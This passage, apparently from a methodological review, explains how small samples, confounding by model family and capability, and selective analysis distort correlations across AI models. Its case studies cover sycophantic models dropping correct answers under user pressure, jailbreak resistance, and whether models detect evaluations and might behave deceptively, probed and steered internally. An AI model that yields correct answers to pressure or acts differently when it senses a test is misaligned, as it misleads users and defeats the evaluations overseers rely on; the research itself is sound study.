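A leave-one-out check recalculates the coefficient with each model removed in turn. If removing one model changes the coefficient a lot, the correlation depends heavily on that model. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, provides enough data for readers to try this. Six models judged whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine or fake, and a simulated user then told them they were wrong. Jittham suspected that models that initially called most reviews genuine would give up fewer correct answers under this pressure, because they had little room to become more agreeable.

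Across the six models, the correlation between the share of reviews a model first called genuine and the share of trials in which it abandoned a correct answer was −0.16. Calculated from the published figures, the correlation is −0.70 without Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.54 without GPT-4.1, so removing one model can turn a weak correlation into a strong one in either direction.

Correlations across larger samples change much less when one model is removed. *STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) proposed a score for predicting how accurate an image classifier will be on unfamiliar kinds of image. The score is high when a classifier gives similar outputs for two images of the same kind of thing and different outputs for unrelated images. Across 27 models, its Spearman correlation with accuracy on one set of unusual photographs was 0.984. Removing any single model left it between 0.982 and 0.988, and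 on four other image sets no removal changed the coefficient by more than 0.026.

Removing one model at a time can fail to reveal that a correlation depends on a particular model if the sample contains a near-duplicate, since the duplicate stays in. Merrill and colleagues removed all of a developer's models at once. In forecasts of measles cases 16 weeks ahead, the correlation between capability and forecast quality was −0.40 with all 28 models. It weakened to −0.20, and was no longer significant, without the three Mistral models, two of which were the same checkpoint under different names.

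Researchers can also test stability with the bootstrap. They draw a new sample of models from the original one, with replacement, so some models appear more than once and others not at all. They recalculate the coefficient, repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Merrill and colleagues did this 10,000 times with 28 models. For forecasts of a simulated strategy game, the correlation was −0.42, and the interval of −0.72 to −0.02 only just excluded zero even with that many models.

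The bootstrap is unreliable with five models. Nearly 10% of the new samples contain only two different models, and because two points always lie on a straight line, those samples give a coefficient of exactly 1 or −1. For the five invented models, 8.6% of samples give exactly 1, so the top of the interval is 1 whatever the true correlation. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) warns that such intervals are too narrow in small samples and calls the common habit of saving the bootstrap for small samples "backward".

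### Why more prompts do not help

A safety study may include thousands of responses, which can make its correlation look better supported than it is. More prompts make each model's unsafe rate more precise. For a true rate $p$ and $N$ independent prompts, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

With the 750 prompts of the modality-gap study and an unsafe rate of 50%, the standard error of a model's unsafe rate is 1.8 percentage points. Ten times as many prompts would cut it to 0.6 points. But the study would still have five models, so the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.71 would still run from −0.46 to 0.98.

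Measuring the rates more precisely can raise the coefficient a little, because random error in either quantity pulls a correlation towards zero. If the models' true unsafe rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, removing the 1.8-point error entirely would raise a coefficient of 0.71 to about 0.72.

In Merrill and colleagues' strategy-game test, 28 models each answered about 330 questions at the longest horizon. That gave some 9,240 scored forecasts, but they treat the correlation as having 28 data points. A study's bootstrap may also resample the test questions while keeping the same models. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of language models' reliability, uses this method and states that its intervals don't account for how the results might change with a different sample of models.

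### Searching for the best coefficient

The p-values above are valid only if the researchers planned one analysis and carried it out. In practice they have many choices. Two ways of measuring distance, five layers and two judges make 20 combinations, before anyone decides which models to exclude. If researchers try several and report the strongest correlation, chance alone can produce an impressive result.

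The next table gives the median absolute value of the strongest correlation coefficient found when the internal measurement and the unsafe rate are unrelated. The values assume that the attempts are independent.

| Attempts | Chance that at least one reaches 0.71, with 5 models | Typical strongest coefficient, with 5 models | Typical strongest coefficient, with 30 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 0.40 | 0.13 |
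| 5 | 63% | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 86% | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 98% | 0.91 | 0.39 |

The first column of percentages comes from the p-value of 0.18 for one attempt. The chance that all $k$ attempts fall short is $(1-0.18)^k$, so the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-(1-0.18)^k$. Real attempts use the same models and often similar measurements, so they are not independent and the inflation is smaller than the table shows. The problem is still far worse with five models than with 30.

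Nothing indicates that Yang and colleagues searched in this way, and they report that a second measure of the gap also correlated strongly with the unsafe rate. But they calculated their correlations from only one of the several sets of images they tested models on, and which of two models is safer can depend on the set. With images from Google, MiniGPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 55.7% of prompts and ShareGPT4V to 47.2%. With images that the benchmark's creators had generated to provoke harmful answers, the rates were 48.0% and 62.3%. In a sample of about five models, one such reversal can change the correlation coefficient considerably.

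The choice of measure can even change the sign of a correlation. Merrill and colleagues scored the same forecasts in two ways. More capable models did better when the score covered only whether a quantity would exceed a single threshold (a correlation of 0.50), but worse when it covered the whole range of outcomes each model considered possible (−0.51). The researchers report both results and trace the difference to the high end of the forecasts, where capable models expected growth to continue. Publishing only one result would have misled readers about the models.

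Some changes to an analysis have a good reason. Mahbub and Biswas found that their score correlated at only 0.311 with performance on a set of chest X-rays labelled for pneumonia. They had calculated the score over 14 conditions, and when they used only the models' pneumonia outputs, the correlation rose to 0.663. The second version fits the task better, but they adopted it because the first result was disappointing, so it needs testing on new data. They also excluded image models that failed a calibration test. That decision looks safer, because the excluded models got almost nothing right and none came close to the cutoff.

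Researchers can correct for a search by including it in the permutation test. They shuffle the unsafe rates among the models, repeat the entire search on the shuffled data, and record the strongest coefficient. After doing this many times, they count the real result as significant only if it is stronger than nearly all the recorded coefficients. The correction works only if the repeated search includes every analysis they tried, which is easier to ensure if they write down their planned analyses before seeing the data.

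### Statistical power and exaggerated results

Statistical power is the probability that a study will get a significant result if a correlation of a given size really exists. For a true correlation of 0.5, five models give a power of about 13%, and ten give about a third. To reach 80%, the conventional target, a study needs roughly

$$n = 3 + \left(\frac{2.80}{z}\right)^2$$

models, where $z$ is the true correlation on Fisher's scale. This comes to 29 models for a true correlation of 0.5, and 13 for 0.71.

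Low power also inflates the correlations that reach significance. With five models, a coefficient has to reach 0.88 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.5, any study of five models that finds a significant positive correlation overstates it by at least 0.38. Journals and readers give more attention to significant results, so the published coefficients will tend to be exaggerated. A later study with more models will probably find a weaker correlation, even if the original researchers made no mistakes.

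Mahbub and Biswas report that, with 27 models, their study had a power of 0.966 to detect a true correlation of 0.7 and 0.682 to detect one of 0.5. It therefore had about a 32% chance of missing a true correlation of 0.5. They also calculate power for the much higher correlations they found, but this is less useful because a very strong observed correlation will always give a high power estimate.

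Jittham's appendix interprets a weak result carefully. The correlation across six models was −0.16, with a p-value of 0.77 and an interval of roughly −0.85 to 0.70. Jittham calls this "inconclusive" and explains that it isn't evidence against the idea that the most agreeable models have little room to drift further. The appendix also states that reliably detecting a true correlation of 0.5 would take 29 models. Jittham is less cautious in recommending at least 15 to 20 models for future work, since 15 would detect such a correlation only about half the time.

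The abstract is less careful about a different claim. It says that "more capable models show larger amplification effects", meaning that user pressure raises the share of reviews they call genuine by more. The six models form three pairs, each with one model trained to reason at length before answering and one without this training:

| Developer | Rise in the reasoning model | Rise in the other model |
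|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11 points | 4 points |
| Anthropic | 12 points | 14 points |
| DeepSeek | 11 points | 15 points |

Only the OpenAI pair fits the abstract's claim, and on average the two groups rose by almost the same amount, 11.3 and 11.0 points. Using a model's initial accuracy on the reviews as a rough measure of capability, the correlation between capability and the rise is −0.06. The data support only the introduction's weaker claim that more capable models "sometimes" drift more.

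### Pairs of models and other dependent data

Researchers sometimes compare models in pairs, for example by checking whether the model with the larger internal measurement also has the higher unsafe rate. Twenty models form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent. Each model belongs to 19 of them, so an error in one model's unsafe rate affects all 19. Huang and colleagues checked their safety score on 153 pairs, which came from only 18 modified models.

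Treating pairs of models as independent data points can make a correlation look far more significant than it is. A correlation of 0.3 across 20 models has a p-value of 0.20. The 20 models form 190 pairs, and a researcher could instead correlate the difference in the internal measurement within each pair with the difference in the unsafe rate. If each pair counts in both directions, the coefficient is again exactly 0.3, because the pairs contain no new information. But entering 190 as the sample size would give a p-value of about 0.00003. A Mantel test avoids this error by shuffling whole models instead of individual pairs, so that all of a model's pairs move together.

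Models themselves can also be less independent than they look, often because they share ancestry or training data. Statisticians express the loss of information as a design effect. If $n$ observations have an average correlation of $\rho$ with one another, the variance of their average is larger than for independent observations by a factor of

$$D = 1 + (n-1)\rho$$

and the effective sample size is $n/D$. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five language models vote on whether software packages were relevant to cryptography. Their votes had an average correlation of about 0.52, which gives a design effect of about 3.1, so the five models provided as much information as 1.6 independent ones. That figure applies to votes on software and not to a correlation between models' properties, but it shows how little a list of five names may contain.

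Merrill and colleagues dealt with this by grouping their 28 models into 16 release lineages and keeping only the most capable model from each. The strategy-game correlation strengthened from −0.42 to −0.68. They also chose one model per lineage at random 10,000 times, and the correlation was negative every time. Near-duplicates therefore probably didn't produce the result, but capability and poor forecasts could still have a common cause.

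### When few models are available

Researchers can often avoid samples as small as five models. *LLM DNA* (2025) compared the behaviour of 305 language models, running each on a single GPU. Models from the same family clustered together, so the 305 count as fewer than 305 independent models, but a study that samples across many families can still have far more than five. Fewer vision-language models are available with public checkpoints from both stages of training.

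Yang and colleagues used the correlation to argue for training new models differently. That claim goes beyond the five models in the sample, so sampling error matters even if no other models exist yet. A stronger version of the objection is that the five would then be the whole population, with no sampling error. That is true only if the aim is to describe those five models, in which case 0.71 is exact apart from measurement error.

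Evidence from a few models doesn't become stronger because more models are hard to get. Researchers who have only five can still publish every data point, report the confidence interval next to the coefficient, and call the result inconclusive when it is. They can also use their computing time to train models that differ only in the suspected cause, which can reveal more than adding a few released models to the plot.

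## Confounding by family, size, data and capability

Testing more models would narrow the interval around the modality-gap correlation of 0.71, but it wouldn't show why the gap and the unsafe rate rise together. If the two have a common cause, a study of 500 models would only estimate a non-causal correlation more precisely.

### What else could link the gap to unsafe answers

In a causal graph, each quantity is a point, and an arrow runs from each cause to its effects. In the modality-gap case, the disputed arrow runs from the gap to the unsafe rate. Several of the developer's choices come before both: the language model to start from, the pretraining captions, the part that connects the vision encoder to the language model, and the fine-tuning method. Each choice can have one arrow to the gap and another directly to the unsafe rate. Pearl calls the resulting route, from the gap back to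 the choice and then forward to the unsafe rate, a back-door path. It can produce a correlation between the gap and the unsafe rate even if the disputed arrow doesn't exist.

The MIR values that Yang and colleagues published show that the gap varies with these choices. Each row below gives the difference in MIR between two of their models.

| Comparison | Difference after pretraining | Difference after fine-tuning |
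|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-13B minus LLaVA-7B | −0.66 | −0.38 |
| LLaVA-7B-LoRA minus LLaVA-7B | 0 | +0.72 |
| LLaVA-13B-LoRA minus LLaVA-13B | 0 | +0.10 |
| ShareGPT4V minus LLaVA-7B | −0.88 | −0.56 |

The larger language model has a smaller gap at both stages, even though its extra layers alone would raise its MIR. ShareGPT4V was trained on better and more varied captions than LLaVA-1.5, but the reduced training data that Yang and colleagues used may also contribute to the difference.

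The direct arrows to the unsafe rate are plausible but harder to establish. A 13B model may have learned to refuse more reliably than a 7B one, and better captions may help a model recognise what a picture shows. MiniGPT-4 connects its vision encoder through a Q-Former, which produces far fewer image tokens than LLaVA's projector, so its prompts are shorter. It also couldn't follow the instructions in two of the study's other safety tests, so some of its harmless answers may be safe only by accident.

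Confounding can also hide a real effect. Full fine-tuning left LLaVA-7B with a smaller gap than LoRA did, but it also changed all of the language model's weights, including those involved in refusing. If those changes weakened refusals, they could mask any safety benefit of the smaller gap.

### Fine-tuning and the loss of refusals

The fine-tuning data is a rival explanation. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues argued in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) that training on visual instructions makes a language model forget some of its earlier safety training, and that harmful examples in the data make this worse. They proposed mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data. Lee and colleagues' fine-tuning of text-only models on harmless examples suggests that harmless data can also make a model forget some of its safety training.

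On this account, the weights that produce refusals have changed, and the distance between image and text tokens may be irrelevant. The main safety comparison by Yang and colleagues can't separate the two explanations, because both the model's training and the form of the prompt changed between measurements. Vicuna-7B, the language model inside LLaVA, gave unsafe answers to 26.1% of the HADES prompts as text alone, while LLaVA-7B-LoRA gave unsafe answers to 68.3% when the prompts came with images from Google.

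The blank-image test in *VLM-GUARD* kept the weights fixed, and harmful answers still more than doubled. Damage to refusals from fine-tuning therefore can't fully explain LLaVA's harmful answers. It could still explain why one vision-language model is less safe than another, because images might weaken refusals by a similar amount in every model, while fine-tuning determines how strong the refusals are before an image is added.

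Researchers could test this by using each model as its own baseline. They would run each fine-tuned model on the harmful prompts with and without images, and correlate the gap with the increase in the unsafe rate when images are added. Subtracting the text-only rate would remove much of the damage that affects both kinds of prompt, but not damage that appears only with images, so the fine-tuning data would remain a possible confounder.

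Only the projector changes during pretraining, so this stage can't damage the language model's refusals. The correlation of 0.78 between the gap after pretraining and the unsafe rate must therefore come from the gap itself, from choices made earlier, or from fine-tuning choices that tend to accompany those earlier choices. ShareGPT4V's developers, for example, changed the training data for their model as a whole.

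### Models with common ancestors

The two LLaVA-7B models share a pretraining run, and so do the two 13B models, so the models in each pair are not independent observations. Species that inherit traits from a common ancestor pose the same problem. *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (Felsenstein, 1985) showed that ordinary tests overstate the significance of correlations across species because they treat each species as independent.

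Suppose a biologist finds that larger animals live longer, but half the sample consists of whales. The whales may have inherited both traits from one ancestor, in which case they are closer to one independent observation than to one per whale. Anthropologists have known a version of this problem since 1889, when Francis Galton raised it about comparisons between societies.

Researchers can respond by keeping only one member of each group. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (Macklin-Cordes and Round, 2022) traces how linguists refined such samples over decades. The method discards most of the data, and the remaining languages may still share undiscovered ancestors.

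Felsenstein's solution was to compare differences. If species A and B split from a common ancestor, any difference between them arose after the split, so it doesn't reflect their shared history. He divided each difference by the amount of variation expected in the time since the split:

$$\frac{x_A-x_B}{\sqrt{v_A+v_B}}$$

Here $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the values of a trait in the two species, and $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the lengths of the branches leading to them. The formula assumes that traits drift at random, with variance proportional to time. The researcher repeats the calculation for deeper splits, using averages in place of the ancestors' values. A tree of five species gives four contrasts for each trait, and the researcher then correlates the contrasts for one trait with those for the other.

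The five LLaVA and ShareGPT4V models illustrate the idea, ignoring branch lengths. For the gap after fine-tuning, the contrast is 0.72 within the 7B pair and 0.10 within the 13B pair. The third contrast is the difference between the two pairs' averages, 0.70, and the fourth compares the LLaVA models with ShareGPT4V. For the gap after pretraining, the first two contrasts are exactly zero, so those pairs provide no evidence about its effect. If the two models in a pair have different unsafe rates, something that happened after pretraining must be responsible.

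With three pretraining runs, ranking the runs by gap and by unsafe rate would give the same order, or exactly the reverse, one time in three by chance. Treating the five checkpoints as five independent observations makes a strong correlation look more surprising than it is.

The full biological method would be difficult to apply to AI models. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure branch length for fine-tuning, and the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA share a training recipe but not their weights. Small trees are also a problem, because one common measure of how closely a trait follows ancestry is unreliable with fewer than 20 species, according to Macklin-Cordes and Round.

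### Detecting shared ancestry in language models

Developers often say little about where a model came from, but researchers can partly reconstruct its ancestry. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted a method from population genetics. They gave models the beginnings of sentences and recorded how each continued them, treating the prompt like a gene and the continuation like a variant of that gene. The similarity between two models is

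$$S=\frac{\sum_g\sum_a P_1(a\mid g)\,P_2(a\mid g)}{\sqrt{\left(\sum_g\sum_a P_1(a\mid g)^2\right)\left(\sum_g\sum_a P_2(a\mid g)^2\right)}}$$

where $P_1(a\mid g)$ is the probability that the first model gives continuation $a$ to prompt $g$. The score is 1 if both models always have the same probabilities and 0 if they never give the same continuation. The researchers settled on 128 prompts with 32 answers to each, and used the resulting distances to draw family trees for 111 open and 45 closed models.

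The method correctly reconstructed the known relationships among five descendants of Mistral 7B. It also placed OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models near one another, although they come from different developers. All three were trained on versions of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Languages also grow more alike when they borrow words from neighbours, and a family tree based only on descent doesn't account for that similarity.

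Yax and colleagues then predicted the scores of 111 open models on six capability benchmarks. They predicted each family's scores using only models from other families, and the predictions had an average correlation of 0.68 with the true scores. Within families, the average correlation was 0.64. A model's origins are therefore a likely confounder in many comparisons, since models that are similar in one respect tend to be similar in others. However, the distances come from the models' outputs, so they measure similarity in behaviour as well as descent.

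*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the weights to test whether two models were trained independently. A network's hidden units, its internal computing elements, have no natural order, because shuffling them along with their connections leaves the network's output unchanged. If two models began training from separate random weights, there is no reason for a unit in one to resemble the unit in the same position in the other. The test pairs the most similar units in the two models and checks whether their positions match. Under its assumptions about training, every order is equally likely for unrelated models, so the p-values are exact.

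The researchers tried this on 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, which form 210 pairs, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used for Llama 2. They used a second method, which works across architectures, to identify which layers of Llama 3.1-8B its developers had used to build the smaller Llama 3.2 models.

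The test counts two models as independent if their initial weights were different, even if they learned from identical data or one was trained on the other's outputs. It can show that two models are related, but a negative result doesn't mean they are separate observations for a study of safety, because their developers may still have used the same refusal examples.

### Capability and safety scores

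Capability can be a confounder even among unrelated models. A more capable model may both represent images and text differently and respond differently to harmful requests. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), the first large study of the question, found that how strongly capability correlates with safety depends on the test.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks and standardised each benchmark. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data vary most, to give each model one overall score. This score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the benchmarks. They calculated its Spearman correlation with each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer.

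| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts | 0.89 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Difficult science questions | 0.78 |
| GCG | Resistance to automatically generated suffixes | −0.28 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resistance to prompts written by people | −0.31 |
| TAP | Resistance to prompts refined by another model | −0.43 |
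| WMDP, biosecurity | Lack of hazardous biological knowledge | −0.88 |

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" found that about half of the safety benchmarks it examined closely tracked general capability. The paper defines "safetywashing" as presenting a capability improvement as a safety improvement, and it recommends that developers of new safety benchmarks report each benchmark's correlation with capability.

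The jailbreak results matter most here because they resemble the unsafe rates in studies of internal measurements. More capable models were somewhat less resistant to jailbreaks, so an internal measurement that merely rose with capability would tend to rise with the unsafe rate too. But the correlations are modest. With 26 models, a coefficient has to reach about 0.39 to be significant, and only the result for TAP would reach that.

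The choice of metric can also confound a result with capability. Ren and colleagues measured how well models' stated confidence matched their accuracy. One metric, the Brier score, correlated with accuracy at 0.955, while another, calibration error, correlated at only 0.201. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration term and a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. It is useful for comparing two versions of one model with similar accuracy, but across models it mostly reflects how many questions each gets right.

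These findings are also correlations across released models, so a high coefficient doesn't prove that capability produced the safety scores. Developers who spend more on training may also spend more on safety. But when the coefficient is high, a study that ignores capability could easily mistake capability for safety.

Later studies disagree on the direction of the relationship. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents are inclined to use dangerous capabilities, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a widely used ranking of chatbots. *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that more capable computer-using agents planned more safely, though it scored each model only on the tasks that model completed.

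*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) re-examines four benchmarks for AI agents and shows how unstable correlations across models can be. The correlation between scores on the R-Judge benchmark and a measure of misalignment was 0.41 in a group of 18 models, but 0.23 across all 25 eligible models. Researchers therefore need to measure how capability relates to the particular unsafe rate, in the particular models, they are studying.

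### Adjusting for size and family

A partial correlation estimates how closely two quantities would be related if a third did not vary. If $x$ is the internal measurement, $y$ the unsafe rate and $z$ the model's size, it is

$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

A correlation of 0.71 between the gap and the unsafe rate would shrink to 0.19 after controlling for model size if size had a correlation of 0.8 with each. Researchers usually measure size as the logarithm of the number of parameters, so that going from 1 billion to 2 billion counts as much as going from 10 billion to 20 billion.

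To control for family, researchers can calculate the correlation within each family, or shuffle the outcomes only among models of the same family and see how often the shuffled data produce a correlation as strong as the real one. This shuffling preserves the differences between families, so they can't make the result look significant.

Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, used both methods on 21 models from five families in a study that wasn't about safety. They wanted to know which measure of shared representations between languages best predicts how well a model trained on a task in English will do it in other languages.

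| Measure | Correlation | After adjusting for size | p-value from shuffling within families |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.014 |
| ANC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| GMM dominance | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.056 |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.93 |

ILO measures how often a token's nearest neighbours come from other languages, and ANC measures whether individual neurons respond alike to a sentence and its translation. With 21 models, both correlations look convincing and hardly change after adjusting for size. ANC distinguishes families that do well from families that do badly, but there is little evidence that it identifies the better models within a family, because shuffling scores within families gave a result at least as strong as ANC's 40% of the time.

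Removing OPT, the one family with almost no multilingual training, lowered the correlation from 0.90 to 0.78 for ILO and from 0.84 to 0.64 for ANC. Holmström and colleagues say that their 21 models count as closer to five when the comparison is between families. They make no causal claim for ILO because varied training data could improve both the shared representations and the results in other languages.

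These adjustments need more data than small studies have. Each quantity that researchers control for reduces precision about as much as losing one model. With five models and one control, the 95% interval around a coefficient of 0.71 runs from −0.79 to 0.99. With two controls, the usual formula gives no interval. Shuffling within families needs even more data. The two LLaVA-7B models can swap places, as can the two 13B models, but ShareGPT4V has no model to swap with. That gives four arrangements, so no p-value can be lower than 0.25.

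A statistical model can instead give each family its own baseline and estimate a single within-family relationship shared by all of them. *Computational Typology* (2025), on the same problem in linguistics, explains that family baselines capture only part of the dependence because they ignore the structure inside each family. For example, two versions of LLaVA-7B are more closely related to each other than to LLaVA-13B, but one baseline for all LLaVA models would treat all three as equally related.

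Controlling for the wrong variable can also introduce errors. Suppose a smaller gap makes a model better at understanding images, which in turn helps it recognise harmful requests. Adjusting for image understanding would then remove some of the effect the researchers wanted to measure. A partial correlation is calculated the same way whether a variable comes before the gap or after it. Drawing a causal graph helps because the researchers must state which order they assume.

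The number of parameters is also only a rough measure of capability, and no adjustment can remove confounding by variables that nobody has measured. Developers seldom publish how many refusal examples they trained on, so a study of released models usually can't control for that number, which may be the most important common cause.

### Does evaluation awareness grow with model size?

A dispute over evaluation awareness shows how much the selection of families can matter. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported that larger models are better at distinguishing tests from real use, and that the increase follows a power law:

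$$d = aN^b$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $d$ is the strength of the internal signal, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. The researchers concluded that size is a major cause of evaluation awareness and that the law can be used to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models.

They measured the signal with 203 pairs of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other real use. At each layer they computed a direction from the difference in average activations, as Huang and colleagues did for refusal. They checked how well this direction separated 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a collection of questions about what models know of their own circumstances. Each model's score was the distance between its AUROC and 0.5 at its best layer.

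Measuring distance from 0.5 counts an AUROC of 0.3 as much as one of 0.7. At 0.3 the direction still separates the two kinds of prompt but ranks them in the wrong order, so it may not represent "being tested" at all. Choosing the best layer also favours larger models, which generally have more layers. With 400 prompts, chance alone moves an AUROC by about 0.03, so this advantage is probably small.

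The study claims to cover 15 models from four families, but it lists only ten checkpoints from those families: five from Gemma 3, two each from Phi-3 and Llama 3.1, and one from GPT-OSS. The total of 15 may include several Qwen 2.5 models that the researchers tested but removed from the main analysis.

The researchers excluded Qwen because its signal followed an unusual pattern across layers and because earlier work suggested that Qwen models had seen benchmark questions during training. They report in an appendix that Qwen's signal did not grow with size. Removing a family whose results contradict the law makes the law look more general than it is. They kept Gemma-3-27B, although it departed from the trend and, like the largest Qwen model, had its strongest signal in one of the first few layers.

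The paper gives neither the exponent $b$ nor a measure of how well the curve fits. A power law with a positive exponent also can't hold indefinitely for this score, because the distance from 0.5 can't exceed 0.5. At best it describes scores within the range of model sizes studied, so it is a weak basis for forecasts about larger models.

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) repeated the measurement with more sizes per family and included Qwen, using the same kind of direction, the same 203 pairs and the same 400 prompts. In Qwen 2.5, the best AUROC rose from 0.711 in the smallest model to 0.792 at 3B, dropped to 0.690 at 7B, and was 0.730 in the largest. In Gemma 2, it fell steadily from 0.756 at 2B to 0.586 at 27B. Across all 11 models, the rank correlation between size and AUROC is −0.52 (p = 0.10), which is opposite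 in sign to the claimed law.

Manek also tested the suspicion that Qwen had memorised the questions. When models were given the first 60% of a question to complete, Qwen's completions were not detectably closer to the original than those of other families, though scores varied widely. In a second test, the questions were harder for every model to predict than similar ones from the same dataset, whereas memorisation should make them easier. The difference was mostly smallest for Qwen, so this test gives the weakest evidence against memorisation for the family under suspicion. Neither test rules out that the models were trained on general discussions of AI testing.

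The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they mostly tested different models.

| Family | Chaudhary and colleagues | Manek |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Gemma 3: 0.27B, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B, 27B |
| Llama | Llama 3.1: 8B, 70B | Llama 3.2: 1B, 3B |
| Phi-3 | 3.6B, 14B | None |
| GPT-OSS | 20B | None |
| Qwen 2.5 | Several from 0.5B to 32B, excluded | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B |

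Qwen 2.5 is the only family in both studies, and it doesn't follow the law in either. If Google changed Gemma's training between versions, the signal could grow with size in Gemma 3 and shrink with size in Gemma 2. The studies also use different scores. Manek took the highest AUROC, which ignores a layer where the direction separates the prompts well but in reverse. The AUROC's distance from 0.5 would count that layer.

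Manek's results are enough to reject a universal law, since that takes only one family that clearly breaks it, but they don't show that size has no influence. Three Gemma models would by chance fall in strictly decreasing order one time in six, and Llama 3.2 has only two sizes. Differences between the families could also come from architecture, data or safety training, as Manek acknowledges.

### Internal signals and what models answer

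Manek's data can also be used to check whether a stronger internal signal correlates with better answers. Each model classified the same 400 prompts as coming from a test or from real use, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5.

| Model | Probe AUROC | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.560 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.492 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.475 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.590 |
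| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.610 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.515 |

The Pearson correlation between AUROC and accuracy, calculated from these figures, is −0.09 across all 11 models, −0.73 within Qwen and +1.00 (rounded) within Gemma. Llama's coefficient is meaningless because, with two models, it can only be 1 or −1.

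The correlation has opposite signs in the two larger families, Qwen and Gemma. Adjusting for size would not have revealed this, because the partial correlation across the 11 models is −0.04. Subtracting each family's average from its models gives a correlation of 0.29, which describes neither Qwen nor Gemma, because this method assumes the relationship is the same in every family.

The difference between the families may be partly chance. The 95% interval for the correlation across the six Qwen models runs from −0.97 to 0.21 (p = 0.10). Gemma has only three models, too few to calculate an interval with the same formula. The overall correlation of −0.09 has an interval from −0.65 to 0.54, so the data are consistent with a moderate relationship in either direction.

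The accuracies also have problems. Llama 3.2 1B has the strongest internal signal, but it gave a usable answer to only 60% of the prompts. Leaving it out changes the overall correlation from −0.09 to 0.07. Manek used only one wording of the question, and a small model may answer badly even if it can tell tests from real use. Among the Qwen models, the 1.5B and 3B have the strongest signals but answer no better than chance. Poor instruction-following could explain this, but not why the smallest Gemma model gave the most accurate answers.

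It is also uncertain what the probes detect. The best layer in Qwen 14B is the first of 48 by Manek's definition of depth, and the activations come from before that layer's attention step. At that point the model has not yet combined information from different tokens, so the probe can respond only to which words and word pieces a prompt contains. It may separate the two kinds of prompt by their vocabulary, even if the model has not recognised that it is being tested.

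The calculations show that AUROC alone is a poor guide to how accurately a model will answer, at least in this sample. They don't show whether models use the internal signal, which researchers can investigate more directly by steering it. They also don't involve unsafe behaviour, since Manek measured only whether models could label the prompts. A study that measured an unsafe rate instead of accuracy would have the same problem with families. Someone who tested only Gemma 2 and someone who tested only Qwen 2.5 could report strong correlations in opposite directions.

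## Interventions inside a model: ablation, steering and patching

Researchers can test whether a model uses a signal that a probe detects by changing the model's activations while it runs and checking whether its answers change. The weights, training data and developer stay the same, so the confounders in comparisons of released models can't explain the result. But an intervention often changes more than the researchers intended.

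### How the three techniques work

Ablation removes part of a model's internal activity. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used it to study chain-of-thought reasoning, the working that a language model writes out before its answer. They relied on sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break an activation down into a small number of active "features" from a large dictionary. They wanted to know whether a model's answer depends on the features that are active both when it answers directly and when it answers after reasoning. The test has three steps:

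1. Run the model on a question without reasoning and record the probability $p$ of its answer.
2. Run it again, but subtract the shared features from the activation $r$ at one layer: $r' = r - \sum_{i \in S} a_i d_i$. Here $S$ is the set of shared features, $a_i$ is how active feature $i$ is, and $d_i$ is its direction.
3. Record the new probability $p'$ and calculate the drop, $\Delta p = p - p'$.

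A large drop means that the answer depended on those features in that run.

Steering adds a vector to the activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built theirs from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they suggested real use or a test, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They averaged the differences in activation between the two versions and rescaled the result to a length of 1, which gave a direction $\hat{v}$. While the model wrote its answers, they changed its activations at one layer to

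$$h' = h + \alpha\, m\, \hat{v}$$

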